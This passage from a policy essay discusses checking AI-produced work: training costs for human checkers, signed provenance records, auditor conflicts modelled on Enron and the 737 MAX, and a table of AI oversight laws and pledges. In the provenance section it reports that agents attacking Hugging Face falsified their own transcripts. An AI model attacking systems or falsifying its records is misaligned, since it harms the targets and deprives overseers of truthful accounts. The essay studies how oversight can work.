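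Paying for training is another difficulty. A firm that trains a checker for three years may lose her to a competitor that trains nobody. In the Farsight interview, Catalini advises juniors to use every AI tool they can get and to build things themselves. This may suit an ambitious programmer, but a trainee doctor has no patients to practise on outside work. The advice also leaves juniors, who can least afford it, to pay for their own training. Public grants, or a levy that firms get back when they train someone, would spread the cost more fairly.

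More training may not make checking cheaper. If experts' wages rise faster than their experience, the formula gives a higher cost per check for more experienced checkers. For example, experts with four times the experience who earn eight times as much cost twice as much per check. Training many people should avoid this by holding wages down, but training a small elite could make it worse.

### Records of who or what produced a work

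A provenance record lists which model produced a piece of work, what data and tools it used, and who approved the result. A digital signature lets anyone detect later changes to the record. An insurer could use such records to give a discount for checked returns, and an investigator could use them to find every return that a faulty model prepared.

A signature doesn't show that a record was true when it was signed. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified their own transcripts, and a signature added afterwards would have preserved the false version. Even an accurate record doesn't show that the work is right. For example, it may correctly show that a named accountant approved a tax return, even though she never read it.

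Catalini and colleagues expect buyers to pay more for work with a credible record, including work labelled "human-made". They recommend using cryptocurrency systems to provide such records. Catalini has a professional interest in these systems as the founder of MIT's Cryptoeconomics Lab, and an ordinary signed database would meet many of the same needs. A label that shows only whether AI was involved may soon be useless for sorting work, since every recent report to curl would be labelled as involving AI, including those that described real vulnerabilities.

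### Auditors, and two older models for them

An independent auditor can check what a buyer can't see, such as whether a company tests its models as it claims. But the company usually pays the auditor, which creates a conflict of interest. Two older systems have operated with this problem for decades, and the table describes how they work in the United States.

| | Audit of a listed company's accounts | Certification of an aircraft |
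|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The company, though a committee of its board chooses the auditor | The manufacturer bears most of the cost, and its own staff do many of the checks for the regulator |
| Access to evidence | The auditor can ask for any record and refuse to approve the accounts | The regulator can demand test results and refuse the certificate |
| Liability | Investors can sue the auditor, and a regulator can punish it | Crash victims' families can sue the manufacturer, but rarely succeed against the regulator |

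Financial auditing and aircraft certification have both failed badly. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while also earning large consulting fees from it, and Enron collapsed in 2001. Boeing's employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX on the regulator's behalf. One 737 MAX crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in total, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the planes' noses down.

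An auditor or a regulator can insist on seeing the evidence and can withhold something the company needs. Most outside evaluators of AI have had neither power. METR, for example, could test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release only because Anthropic allowed it. Changing who pays these evaluators would help less than giving them a right to evidence and ensuring that a company faces consequences when they refuse to sign off. AI evaluators also lack the detailed standards that accountants and aircraft engineers have built up, so two careful evaluators could reach different verdicts on the same model.

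### What the new laws and pledges check

Several governments and companies have adopted or proposed outside checks on AI. Most examine AI systems, the companies behind them, or both, and one covers the auditors.

| Measure | What it checks | Force |
|---|---|---|
| EU powers over general-purpose models | Systems and companies | Binding, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Companies | Annual audits from 2028 |
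| California's SB 813, in its 2025 text | Systems and their developers | Voluntary certification by private bodies |
| California's AB 1405, in its 2025 text | The auditors themselves | Compulsory registration with the state |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Companies | Voluntary |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Systems and the companies' conduct | The companies' own pledges |

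The EU's powers come closest to those of an aircraft regulator. The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike an aircraft maker, the company doesn't need the regulator's approval before it releases a model.

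The 2025 version of SB 813 offers developers some protection in lawsuits if a state-approved private body has certified their system. This gives developers a reason to seek certification, but it also weakens liability, and certifiers competing for customers could be tempted to be lenient. AB 1405 deals with part of that problem by registering auditors and letting people report their misconduct to the state. This can expose dishonest auditors, but it doesn't ensure that registered auditors are competent.

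The accord provides for outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it in court. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a laboratory for an outside organisation, could see far more than an annual auditor, including training runs and incidents as they happen. But they would depend on the laboratory for that access, and might come to see problems the way its staff do. The accord would be worth much more if evaluators had the right to report their findings publicly without the laboratory's permission.

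None of these measures checks individual pieces of work. An audit might establish that the tax firm's AI supplier tests its models properly, but no auditor would look at a particular customer's return. The customer depends on the firm to check her return, or on a court that can make the firm pay after an error is found.
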